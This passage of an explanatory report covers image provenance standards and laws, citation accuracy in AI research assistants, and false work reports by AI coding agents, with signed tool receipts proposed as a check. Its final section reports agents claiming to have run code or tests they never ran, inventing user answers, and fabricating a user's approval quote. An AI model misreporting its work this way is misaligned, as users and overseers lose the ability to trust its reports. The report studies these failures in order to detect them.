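AI companies also sign content, but not consistently. Gregory lists Google, OpenAI and TikTok among the users of the standard. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai generator, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

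Signing achieves little if the platform where people see a picture discards the record. Platforms usually convert uploads to smaller files, and a re-encoded file no longer matches the fingerprint, even if the picture looks the same. To preserve the record, the platform would have to write and sign a new manifest that includes the old one.

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), The Washington Post uploaded the same AI-generated video to eight platforms and checked whether each one told users what it was. According to *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025), only YouTube did, its notice was hard to find, and most platforms had stripped or ignored the metadata. One video cannot give a reliable labelling rate for any platform, but the test shows that metadata from the generator was not enough to produce a visible label on seven of the eight.

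Indicator has also tested platforms' labelling and traces some of the failures to generators that attach no record. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator that its results confirm that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". In another audit, Indicator compared its results with public promises by Meta, LinkedIn and Google to help users recognise AI content. Meta made its promise in February 2024.

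Support has improved since the Post's test. In September 2026 Google added Content Credentials to its Messages app on Android. Users press and hold a picture, tap "Info" and look for a section on how it was made (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). A file without credentials has no such section. Because the check requires opening a menu, users will probably do it only when they already doubt a picture.

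### Why a missing record proves little

For a photograph to reach a reader with its record, the camera must sign it, any editing software must preserve the record, and the platform must display it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of photographs start with a signature, half pass only through software that keeps it, and one platform in eight shows it, as in the Post's test. The share of genuine photographs that arrive with a visible record is then

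r = 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.125 ≈ 1.9%

If four in five AI images start with a record and nobody edits them, the share that arrive with one is a = 0.80 × 0.125 = 10%. The effect of finding no record on the odds that an image is AI-generated is

odds afterwards = odds before × (1 − a) / (1 − r)

If one image in five is AI-generated, finding no record lowers the probability that an image is AI-generated from 20 per cent to about 19, so a missing record is almost no evidence either way. If 90 per cent of genuine photographs arrived with a record, a missing one would raise the probability to 69 per cent.

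The result is the same as for a registry with poor coverage, where most failed lookups concern real works. Partial adoption can therefore do harm. If readers start to suspect unsigned pictures too early, they will mostly doubt people with older phones or people whose pictures passed through a platform that removed the record.

A forger can also remove a record on purpose. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* calls this trivial, and C2PA states that its design does not protect against it. Labels that identify images as AI-made are therefore useful mainly for images whose makers are willing to disclose their origin. However, a photographer who wants people to believe a picture has a reason to keep the camera's record.

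### Watermarks and fingerprint lookup

Two techniques can recover a lost record. A watermark hides a code in the pixels, where it can survive when a platform discards the rest of the file's data. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of the picture that changes only slightly when the picture is slightly altered. The signer stores this fingerprint with the manifest in a database, and anyone who finds a copy of the picture without its manifest can search for the manifest there. C2PA calls both techniques soft bindings. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) explains that a watermark usually carries only an identifier, which also points to a record stored elsewhere.

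Tolerance for small changes creates a new problem. Imagine perceptual hashes of 64 bits, with two pictures counting as the same if their hashes differ in at most ten bits. If unrelated pictures had random hashes, the chance that two of them matched would be

(1 / 2⁶⁴) × [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,10)] ≈ 1 in 100 million

where C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 64. A search in a database of a billion pictures would then return about ten unrelated ones. A limit of four bits would practically eliminate such accidents, but it would also lose more copies that somebody had cropped or compressed.

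*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that an attacker could also deliberately craft a false picture whose soft binding matches that of a genuine one, so that the false picture inherits the genuine record. It also describes files in which the two methods conflict, for example when a valid manifest and a watermark give different origins. Software that reads only one will miss the contradiction. Checking both takes little work, and a conflict gives a person a specific reason to investigate.

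Google marks the output of its AI models with a watermark called SynthID. In October 2026 it opened its detector to the public worldwide, in English, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、AIコンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector」一般提供* (2026). Two weeks later Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who had posted the images denied this. They may have been mistaken, since a phone's editing tool can use AI without making it obvious, but Google then updated the detector, which suggests that at least some of the results were false alarms.

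Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but as with reference checkers, even a low rate will produce many wrong accusations if most of the pictures people submit are genuine. Forgers can also alter a picture until a public detector passes it. Restricting a detector to a few trusted organisations makes this harder, but then most readers cannot check pictures themselves.

### What the law now requires

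Lawmakers in the EU and California have made some of this compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market.

The Act does not prescribe a technique, but a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Under its first draft, from December 2025, providers would combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark because neither is sufficient alone. The rules extend beyond pictures, and Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, reports that they led Anthropic to watermark the text its models write.

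California's SB 942 requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer a free tool that detects it. A second law, AB 853, postponed these duties from January to August 2026 and added others for platforms and camera makers.

| Law | Who must act | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers | Mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
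| SB 942 | Large AI providers | Embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free detector | 2 August 2026 |
| AB 853 | Large online platforms | Show provenance data and not knowingly remove it | 1 January 2027 |
| AB 853 | Makers of cameras and phones | Offer a provenance record on new devices | 1 January 2028 |

The duties already in force apply to AI output, but the main gap is that platforms may still discard the marks. From January 2027, California's rule for platforms will address the failure that the Post observed. If companies apply the rule everywhere instead of building a separate version for one state, it could do more to preserve records than another generation of cameras that sign their photos. None of these laws can stop someone from running an AI model on their own computer and removing the code that adds the mark.

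### Incentives and the privacy objection

Signing a picture benefits the photographer when others are likely to dispute it, as with evidence of a crime or an image from a war. Gregory and colleagues at WITNESS began building tools for this 15 years ago, after people dismissed real footage from Syria as fake. For holiday pictures, the benefit is close to zero. Few people will switch on a signing mode in advance, so signing by default, as the Pixel does, will produce far more signed pictures than an opt-in feature.

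Camera makers can sell authenticity to news agencies and other professionals, as Sony does. Nikon's experience shows the risk, because publicly breaking a promise of authenticity may hurt a maker's reputation more than never making one. Organisations that fear impersonation have a simpler reason to sign their material. According to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, the British government is testing Content Credentials on some of its own material. It can do this without cooperation from photographers or AI companies.

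AI companies and platforms have less reason to adopt C2PA voluntarily. A label can make a generated picture less useful to the customer who asked for it. Platforms have to do engineering work to preserve and show provenance records, which mostly benefit readers. They also have a legitimate reason to remove metadata, because a photo's location data can reveal someone's home address. Meta helps to run C2PA but apparently doesn't sign its own generator's output, which suggests that joining a standards group is easier than following the standard. Legal duties are most likely to change behaviour among these companies.

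The same record that helps a photographer show that a picture is authentic can also expose the photographer. Fortune (2025) notes that the metadata can include times, locations, edits and links to identity systems such as government IDs. The system is formally voluntary, but others may put less trust in pictures from people who decline to use it. Masnick retells a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. She then films corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass the footage to journalists anonymously. Although she has not used AI, the file's record might identify her.

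Today she could remove the manifest before sending the file. Watermarks and fingerprint lookup would make that less effective, because they are designed to recover a record after someone has removed it. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines outside databases of such metadata and their connections to identity systems. A database that returned the full manifest to anyone with a copy of the footage would help the company find her.

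A picture can have a trustworthy record without naming its author. Google designed the Pixel's certificates so that outsiders cannot link pictures to each other or to the photographer. All of Apple's reference images carry the same Apple signature, and Apple promises that it can revoke a fraudulent image without revealing who took it. This protection increases dependence on the manufacturer, which decides which images to revoke. It also covers only the manufacturer's own system, so the filmmaker could shoot with an anonymous camera and still identify herself when her editing program signs the finished cut.

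## Research assistants that cite real pages

An AI research assistant searches the web or a document collection and writes an answer with a link to a source beside each claim. Developers can almost rule out invented references with a simple design, and in recent tests nearly every link from the leading models worked. However, the linked pages often don't support the claims. In a 2026 comparison of 14 models, this was true of about a quarter of the best model's citations and around half of the citations from most other models.

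### Citing by retrieved ID

In the design Tay describes, the model writes only an identifier and a program fills in the reference. Tay's example is a question about Singapore's oldest public branch library. Suppose the search step returns three passages, each with a random code. The passage coded QKTZ states that Singapore's first public branch library was in Queenstown. The model writes a sentence and attaches a code, which the program accepts only if it is one of those three.

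| Sentence the model writes | Code | Program's response | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oldest branch library is in Queenstown | QKTZ | Accepts | A real source that roughly supports the claim |
| The same sentence | QKZT | Rejects an unknown code | No invented reference |
| The same sentence | BVMW, a passage on opening hours | Accepts | A real source on something else |
| The largest branch library is in Queenstown | QKTZ | Accepts | A real source and an unsupported claim |
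| The Queenstown library is popular with students | None | Has nothing to check | A claim without a source |

Even the first row has a small gap. A passage about the first library supports a sentence about the oldest one only if the first library still exists. The program cannot detect this gap because it compares only codes. If the search retrieves a fake paper, that paper gets a valid code like any other document.

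The choice of codes affects how many errors the program catches. If the system numbers 20 sources from 1 to 20, a wrong number in that range always leads to a real source, much as an invented case citation often leads to a real case. If the system instead gives each source a random four-letter code, there are 456,976 possible codes, so a randomly invented one would match one of the 20 sources about once in 23,000 attempts. Random codes do not help if the model copies the code of the wrong source.

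Such mix-ups are a particular risk in deep research systems, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems that divide this work among a planner, several researchers and a writer. These systems keep a numbered registry of every web address the agents have verified, but each researcher's notes are also numbered separately. Source 3 in one note may therefore be a different page from source 3 in another, and the guidelines for the study's human annotators warn against confusing them. If the writer model confuses them, it still cites a real page that an agent has verified.

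Tay cites a 2023 thesis which found that three early academic tools, Scopus AI, Elicit and SciSpace, did not fabricate references. Those tools search a fixed collection. An assistant on the open web has no such collection, but it can save the pages it opens for a question and allow citations only to those pages. The registry of verified addresses could be used for this.

### Quotations copied from the source

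A reader who follows a link may still have to search a long page for the relevant words, so some systems also give a quotation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answered a question and then quoted a page found through Google Search. While the model was writing a quotation, software allowed only words that continued an exact passage from the page. In simplified notation, the probability of the next token x became

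P′(x | text so far) = P(x | text so far) / Z, if the quotation with x added occurs in the page, and 0 otherwise

where Z rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This makes a misquotation impossible. Without the restriction, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75 per cent of the time after brief training.

An exact quotation can still be useless as evidence. As a baseline for GopherCite, Menick and colleagues paired correct answers to factual questions with different sentences from Wikipedia. People then rated whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the sentence was enough to verify it.

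| Genuine text shown with the correct answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence | 3.5% |
| The first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence that best matched the words of the question and answer | 51.3% |
| The evidence supplied with the dataset | 83.5% |

All four kinds of evidence would pass an exact-quotation check. GopherCite scored 80 per cent on these questions and 67 per cent on questions that called for an explanation. When it skipped the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the scores rose to 90 and 80 per cent.

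Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar check in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had AI models argue about a short story that the judges could not read. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if it matched exactly. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

Developers can now buy this kind of check as a standard feature. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a version for Claude models. The service splits each document into sentences, the model outputs pointers to them, and software extracts the words. For the claim that the grass is green, a developer might receive the document's number, the character positions 0 to 20, and the sentence stored there. The programmer Simon Willison connects the feature to Deterministic Quoting, an earlier pattern described by Matt Yeung, in which software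 copies the quotation so that the model cannot alter it.

According to Anthropic, every citation the feature returns points to a document and location that the developer supplied. The feature does not guarantee that every claim gets a citation, and Anthropic tells developers who extract data, in its documentation, to check for missing citations themselves. The feature cannot cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text.

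The free assistants that many people use for news evidently lacked such a safeguard in mid-2025. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested four of them with the BBC. Its report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found that 12 per cent of the 1,053 answers containing quotations had significant errors in those quotations. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave three quotations that did not match the cited pages. Two seem to be invented, and the third changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". A search of the cited pages would have caught all three.

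### How a genuine quotation misleads

GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and correctly quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books when asked what they do to them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. On a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, people rated 59.3 per cent of its answers as plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent as truthful and informative.

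Menick and colleagues point out that the requirement to quote encourages such answers. Probably no web page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a model has nothing to quote in support of the truthful answer. Claims about absence are also hard to support with quotes. To show that no American president was ever an AI researcher, a model would have to quote evidence about every president's career.

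A model can also choose its evidence selectively, for example by quoting one study and leaving out several that failed to replicate it. GopherCite's design did nothing to prevent this, because it wrote the answer first:

P(answer, quotation | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) · P(quotation | answer, question, pages)

The model writes its answer first and then selects a quotation that fits it. Nothing in this process makes the model report a passage that contradicts the answer.

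The debate experiments give some idea of how much selection matters. In one condition, a single adviser argued for one of two possible answers, and that answer was wrong half the time. In another, two advisers argued for opposite answers. Both conditions used the same tool for verifying quotations.

| What the judge received | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
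| One adviser with verified quotations | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposing advisers with verified quotations | 76% | 88% |

A single adviser barely raised the AI judges' accuracy above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though the judges could rely on the wording of its verified quotations. Selective quotation was only part of the problem, because the advisers also made their own arguments. The judges became less accurate as Khan and colleagues made the single adviser more persuasive, but more accurate as opposing advisers became more persuasive. A research assistant normally works like the single adviser, but developers could add a second model that searches the same sources for passages that count against the answer.

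An AI assistant can quote a source accurately but attribute the words to the wrong person. In the EBU study, ChatGPT attributed a description of the Ukraine minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to President Zelensky, but the cited article attributes it to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. In another answer, Gemini cited a satirical radio segment as a serious source on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. To detect these errors, a program would have to examine the text around the quotation and the kind of page it comes from.

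### Working links, relevant pages and supported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether links worked, whether the pages were relevant and whether they supported the claims citing them. They had 14 models write research reports and used a program to pair each sentence with its links. A link counted as working if the page loaded. An AI judge then read up to 5,000 characters of the page and decided whether it was on the same subject as the sentence. Finally, an AI judge decided whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. A citation failed this check if the page contradicted the facts, did not mention them or left the judge uncertain.

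| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Newer models have overtaken these. The ranking is also less precise than its decimal places imply. Onweller and colleagues report using 130 questions, but the share of questions for which each model produced a properly cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth. A figure such as 83.3 per cent is impossible with 130 questions, so the comparison probably used about 30 per model.

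Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls the agent could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6 to 16.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, more than 92 per cent of links worked and more than 92 per cent of pages were relevant. The researchers attribute the fall to an excess of material, which makes it harder for models to match each fact to its source page.

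The scoring may have exaggerated the fall. The judge compared each sentence with one link at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from three pages could fail three times even if the pages supported it together. Agents that read more pages probably write more such sentences. A link at the end of a passage also counted as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was not meant to cover them. Judging each sentence against all its links together would show how much of the fall is real.

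Medical answers had similar problems in an earlier study. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system called SourceCheckup and used it to check seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions, comparing about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by the cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

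Judging by those two figures, GPT-4o's errors seem to cluster. If every statement had an independent 70 per cent chance of being supported, only 17 per cent of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵). In fact, a little over half of GPT-4o's answers were. Unless most answers were very short, the unsupported statements must be concentrated in some of them, so a reader who finds one has reason to be more suspicious of the rest of that answer.

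The EBU study used journalists instead of an AI judge. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent, and a significant problem with sources in 31 per cent. The sourcing problems included missing links and pages that did not support the claim.

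Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent for both Copilot and Perplexity. In 42 per cent of its answers, Gemini didn't link to a specific page. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU suggests that this may have led Gemini to name the broadcaster as a source without linking to it, so users who don't make that request might see fewer false attributions.

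Some links had no connection with the answer. The Finnish broadcaster Yle calls these "ceremonial citations", because they give an impression of thorough research. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. A relevance check would easily remove these links, but not a page on the right subject that lacks the claimed fact. The results of Onweller and colleagues suggest that this second failure is more common.

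A source can support a claim and still be a poor basis for a decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, therefore adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose. That depends on its date, the study's design and patients, and the institution behind it. Registries hold some of this information, such as dates, but a program would still need information about how the reader intends to use the answer.

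### Using a second model to check support

The studies by Onweller et al. and Wu et al. both depend on automated support checking. Software breaks an answer into separate claims and retrieves the page cited for each. A second AI model then decides whether the page entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the page must also accept the claim. In the library example, a strict judge would reject the sentence about the oldest library because the passage mentions only the first one, while a lenient judge would accept it.

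Judges of this kind agree with people fairly often, but far from always. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark, AttributionBench, on which a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 reached an F1 score of only 80 per cent. Current models are much stronger. Wu and colleagues report that doctors' independent assessments of sources supported the study's results. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they do not report how often it agreed with the reviewers.

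People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim, which limits how high any agreement rate can go. Onweller and colleagues mention a study of 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous human labels substantially changed the ranking of the checkers.

Moderate error rates can distort the results a great deal. If t is the true share of supported claims, a the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and b the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts, the judge reports

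reported support = a · t + b · (1 − t)

If the judge accepted 80 per cent of supported claims and 10 per cent of unsupported ones, a model whose true rate was about 95 per cent would score 76.8 per cent, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5. These error rates are illustrative, but the absolute figures in the comparison are uncertain unless the judge's actual error rates are measured.

The same judge could still help find errors, because unsupported claims are much more common than invented references. If 40 per cent of claims are unsupported, three in four of its flags would be correct. But as assistants improve, false alarms will become as big a problem as they are for reference checkers. If only 5 per cent of claims are unsupported, about one in five flags will be correct.

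A common objection is that this method is circular. If a language model cannot be trusted to report a page accurately, there seems little reason to trust another to check it. Two models trained on similar text may misread a passage in the same way. Onweller and colleagues also cite evidence that AI judges favour their own writing and are swayed by the order in which they receive material.

The judge has an easier task than the writer, who has to select facts from dozens of pages and combine them, while the judge compares one claim with one page. The debate experiments give this some support, since AI judges who had never seen the story were right 76 per cent of the time when better-informed models argued both sides. More importantly, people can check a sample of the judge's decisions and measure its errors. Confidence in the judge then comes from human checks, so the reasoning is not circular.

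This reply works for estimating how often a system errs, if the sample resembles the material the judge will check. It is weaker for a single claim, where agreement between writer and judge may only mean that they made the same mistake. Onweller and colleagues suggest using several judges and adding fixed rules. A simple rule might require every number and date in the claim to appear on the cited page. That would flag converted currencies and rounded figures even when they are correct, but it would not miss errors for the same reasons a language model does.

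### Pages that change or disappear

A dead link can mean that a page has been removed or moved, or that it never existed. In the EBU study, several assistants invented plausible addresses on the broadcasters' own websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such links on controversial subjects would think it had removed the articles.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to distinguish stale links from hallucinated ones. They classed a failed link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it had none. Among ten models and research agents, most of them from 2025 or earlier, between 5 and 18 per cent of links failed.

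| System | Links that failed | Stale | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |

A high share of stale links suggests that the system found real pages through an outdated search index. GPT-4o had no stale links, so it probably made up the addresses that failed. Rao and colleagues call their figures for hallucinated links lower bounds. That is doubtful, because the archive never saved some real pages, and these count as hallucinated once they disappear.

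The researchers also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that tests a link and looks for an archived copy. They had three models answer 435 questions with urlhealth available as a tool. The share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures must miss some bad links, since the paper also lists 1.8 per cent of GPT-5.1's final links as probably hallucinated. Even so, the improvement is large for such a simple check.

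The program could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers tried a sample of these in a real browser, 89 per cent led to pages that were live or merely blocked. An assistant that deleted every unclassified link would lose many good sources. The model also has to act on the result, and a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

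A page that still loads may have changed since the assistant read it. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, two reviewers judged whether ChatGPT's sources supported its claims. They used the pages as they stood at the time of review and did not systematically consult archived versions. If a hospital had updated its advice in the meantime, the reviewers could have classed a correct citation as unsupported.

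An archived copy from the time of the citation can settle such cases. Suppose an assistant quotes a sentence and a program later searches for it on the live page and in the copy:

| Live page | Archived copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | The quotation was and still is accurate |
| Not found | Found | The page changed after the assistant cited it |
| Not found | Not found | The assistant misquoted, or the page changed before the archive saved it |
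| Found | Not found | Someone added the words later, or the copy is incomplete |

A content hash, the kind of fingerprint used in signed photographs, takes less space to store than a copy of the page. The assistant computes the hash when it reads the page, and a program can recompute it later. If the hashes match, the page is unchanged, but a mismatch doesn't show whether someone reversed the article's conclusion or only changed a date in the footer. Hashing only the cited passage avoids most harmless mismatches, but it doesn't detect a correction added elsewhere on the page.

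Hashes are most useful with saved copies. Copyright may prevent an AI company from publishing its copy of a newspaper article, but the company can publish the hash when it gives the answer. In a dispute, it can show the copy to a court or an auditor, who can check that it matches the hash. The company must deposit the hash with a third party, such as a timestamp authority, when it gives the answer. Otherwise it could later replace both the copy and the hash. A public archive provides the text, the date and an independent keeper, but only for pages it can save.

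Some pages become misleading without changing. In 2025, the BBC's testers asked Copilot about bird flu, and it answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A hash or an archived copy would only have confirmed that the article had not changed. The useful check here is the publication date, which a program can often read from the page and display beside the link.

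## Test results and logs reported by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can run commands, edit files and use other software on its own. Its test runs can't be looked up in a registry or a web archive, so when it reports that a program passed its tests, its own account is the only evidence unless other software recorded the run. These accounts are sometimes false. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the non-profit research lab Transluce found severe overstatement in 1.8 per cent of the sessions it examined from a public dataset. Signed records of what an agent ran would expose many false reports, but most systems that produce them for agents are still prototypes.

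### Agents that describe work they did not do

Transluce first drew attention to the problem in April 2025, with tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. Asked for a random prime number, it described generating and testing one in Python. When the user found that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake. The researchers noticed the first cases in their own conversations with the model. They then had AI agents question it many more times, and used language models to search the transcripts for false claims. Because they looked for questions that would provoke such claims, the tests could not measure how often ordinary users would encounter them.

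Transluce's later study covers ordinary use, drawing on 8,600 coding sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and the lab's own work. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, listed the agent's claims to the user about its work and compared each with the tool outputs in the transcript. A claim counted as overselling if the outputs contradicted it, or if the agent reported a check it had never made. A caveat excused the agent only if it named the specific gap. The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, and a second model then argued against each severe verdict.

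In one severe case, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a software project, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved them all in a file of decisions that other agents would treat as final. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

The 1.8 per cent figure covers only severe cases in SWE-chat, so the share of sessions with any false report must be higher. The judge also had trouble with omissions, because it had to read a whole transcript to establish that something was missing. The figure can't be used to rank models, because the models worked on different tasks.

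### What the AI companies measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives how often a model's final report clearly contradicted what the model had done in training. On tasks shared by all the models compared, the rate was 0.59 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Other recent models had rates between 0.16 and 0.30 per cent, so most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.1.

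Another Anthropic test, which measured how often models wrote dishonest summaries of failed coding sessions, produced much higher figures. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that analysed an earlier system card, Sonnet 4.6 did so 65.2 per cent of the time and Fable 5 only 4.6 per cent.

The two rates for Sonnet 4.6 differ by a factor of about 140. The first is the number of clear-cut contradictions divided by all training episodes, including those in which the model succeeded. The second covers only failures. A user deciding whether to believe a report of success needs to know the share of reported successes that are false, which neither rate gives. If an agent fails at one task in five and misreports 4.6 per cent of its failures as successes, about 1.1 per cent of its reported successes are false.

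OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they do not show how often either model made false reports. The news site Forkast describes one false report from GPT-5.6 Sol's system card, in which the model edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

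Agents also misreport what people have told them. During internal use at Anthropic, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. A program could have caught this by searching the user's stored messages for the quoted words, just as a program can check quotations in court filings.

### A signed record of a test run

When a model requests a test, separate software called the runtime executes the command and returns the output. The runtime can therefore keep a record that does not depend on the model's honesty. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that works this way. For each command, the runtime writes and signs a receipt, then gives the model the output and the receipt's number. The model must cite that number when it reports the result, and it never has access to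 the signing key.

One agent in the Transluce study ran a project's tests and correctly reported that 256 had passed and 8 had been left out. A record of that run could look like this, with the counts and duration taken from the study and the other details invented:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record number | R-1042 |
| Command | Run all tests except the integration tests |
| Input hash | Fingerprint of the command and of the code under test |
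| Output hash | Fingerprint of the complete test output |
| Result | 256 passed, 0 failed, 8 left out |
| Time | 14:02:10 UTC, lasting 5.52 seconds |
| Signature | Computed from the fields above with the runtime's key |

When the agent reports its result, a program looks up the record number, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the fields:

| Agent's claim, citing R-1042 unless stated | Program's finding |
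|---|---|
| 256 tests passed and 8 were left out | Matches the record |
| All 264 tests passed | Contradicts the count |
| 256 tests passed, citing R-1077 | No such record exists |
| 256 tests passed, but the agent edited the code afterwards | The finished code no longer matches the input hash |
| The new menu link appears on the page | Nothing in the record settles this |

The check in the fourth row catches an agent that tests its code, makes one more change and delivers the untested result. The last row resembles another case from the Transluce study, in which an agent listed a menu link as verified although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. A record would show that the agent requested the page and was redirected to the login screen, but someone would still have to decide whether that supported the claim.

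Basu's receipts use an HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key k:

signature = HMAC(k, number | tool | input hash | output hash | time)

Basu states that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the formula does not include the count. Someone could change 256 to 264 in the stored receipt and the signature would still verify. The developer can fix this by adding the count to the formula, or the checker can recount from the stored output, whose hash is signed. An HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. That may be acceptable within one company, but a customer or auditor needs a digital signature with a separate public key. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a similar system, uses such signatures.

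Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated agent responses, 1,200 of which contained an inserted falsehood. NabaOS detected 94.2 per cent of invented tool calls, 87.6 per cent of wrong counts and 78.4 per cent of invented sources, and took about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91 per cent, but the rates for the six types of falsehood, which were equally common, average 87 per cent. The rates by language do average 91 per cent, so one of the two breakdowns is probably wrong.

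The system wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the honest responses. If 1.8 per cent of an agent's reports were false, as in the Transluce sessions, fewer than three in ten flags would be correct. Most of these errors are avoidable, because they arise when software has to interpret the agent's sentences. If Tay's design for references were applied to test results, the agent would write only the record number, and the program would insert "256 passed, 8 left out" from the record. The agent could still choose the wrong record but could not misstate the count.

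*Epistemic Guard* checks an agent's reply before the user sees it. If the agent claims to have changed something, such as a file or a booking, the claim must match a signed record from the same turn. The records show whether the system rejected a command before running it or the command ran and failed. If the agent reported either as a success, its claim would contradict the record, and the user would learn which had happened.

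When a test takes little time or compute and gives the same result every time, rerunning it is better than trusting any record. Basu recommends this for autonomous agents whose individual steps the runtime can't observe. Records matter most for work that is hard or impossible to repeat, such as a week-long simulation or a query to a database that has since changed.

### Standards for recording and signing

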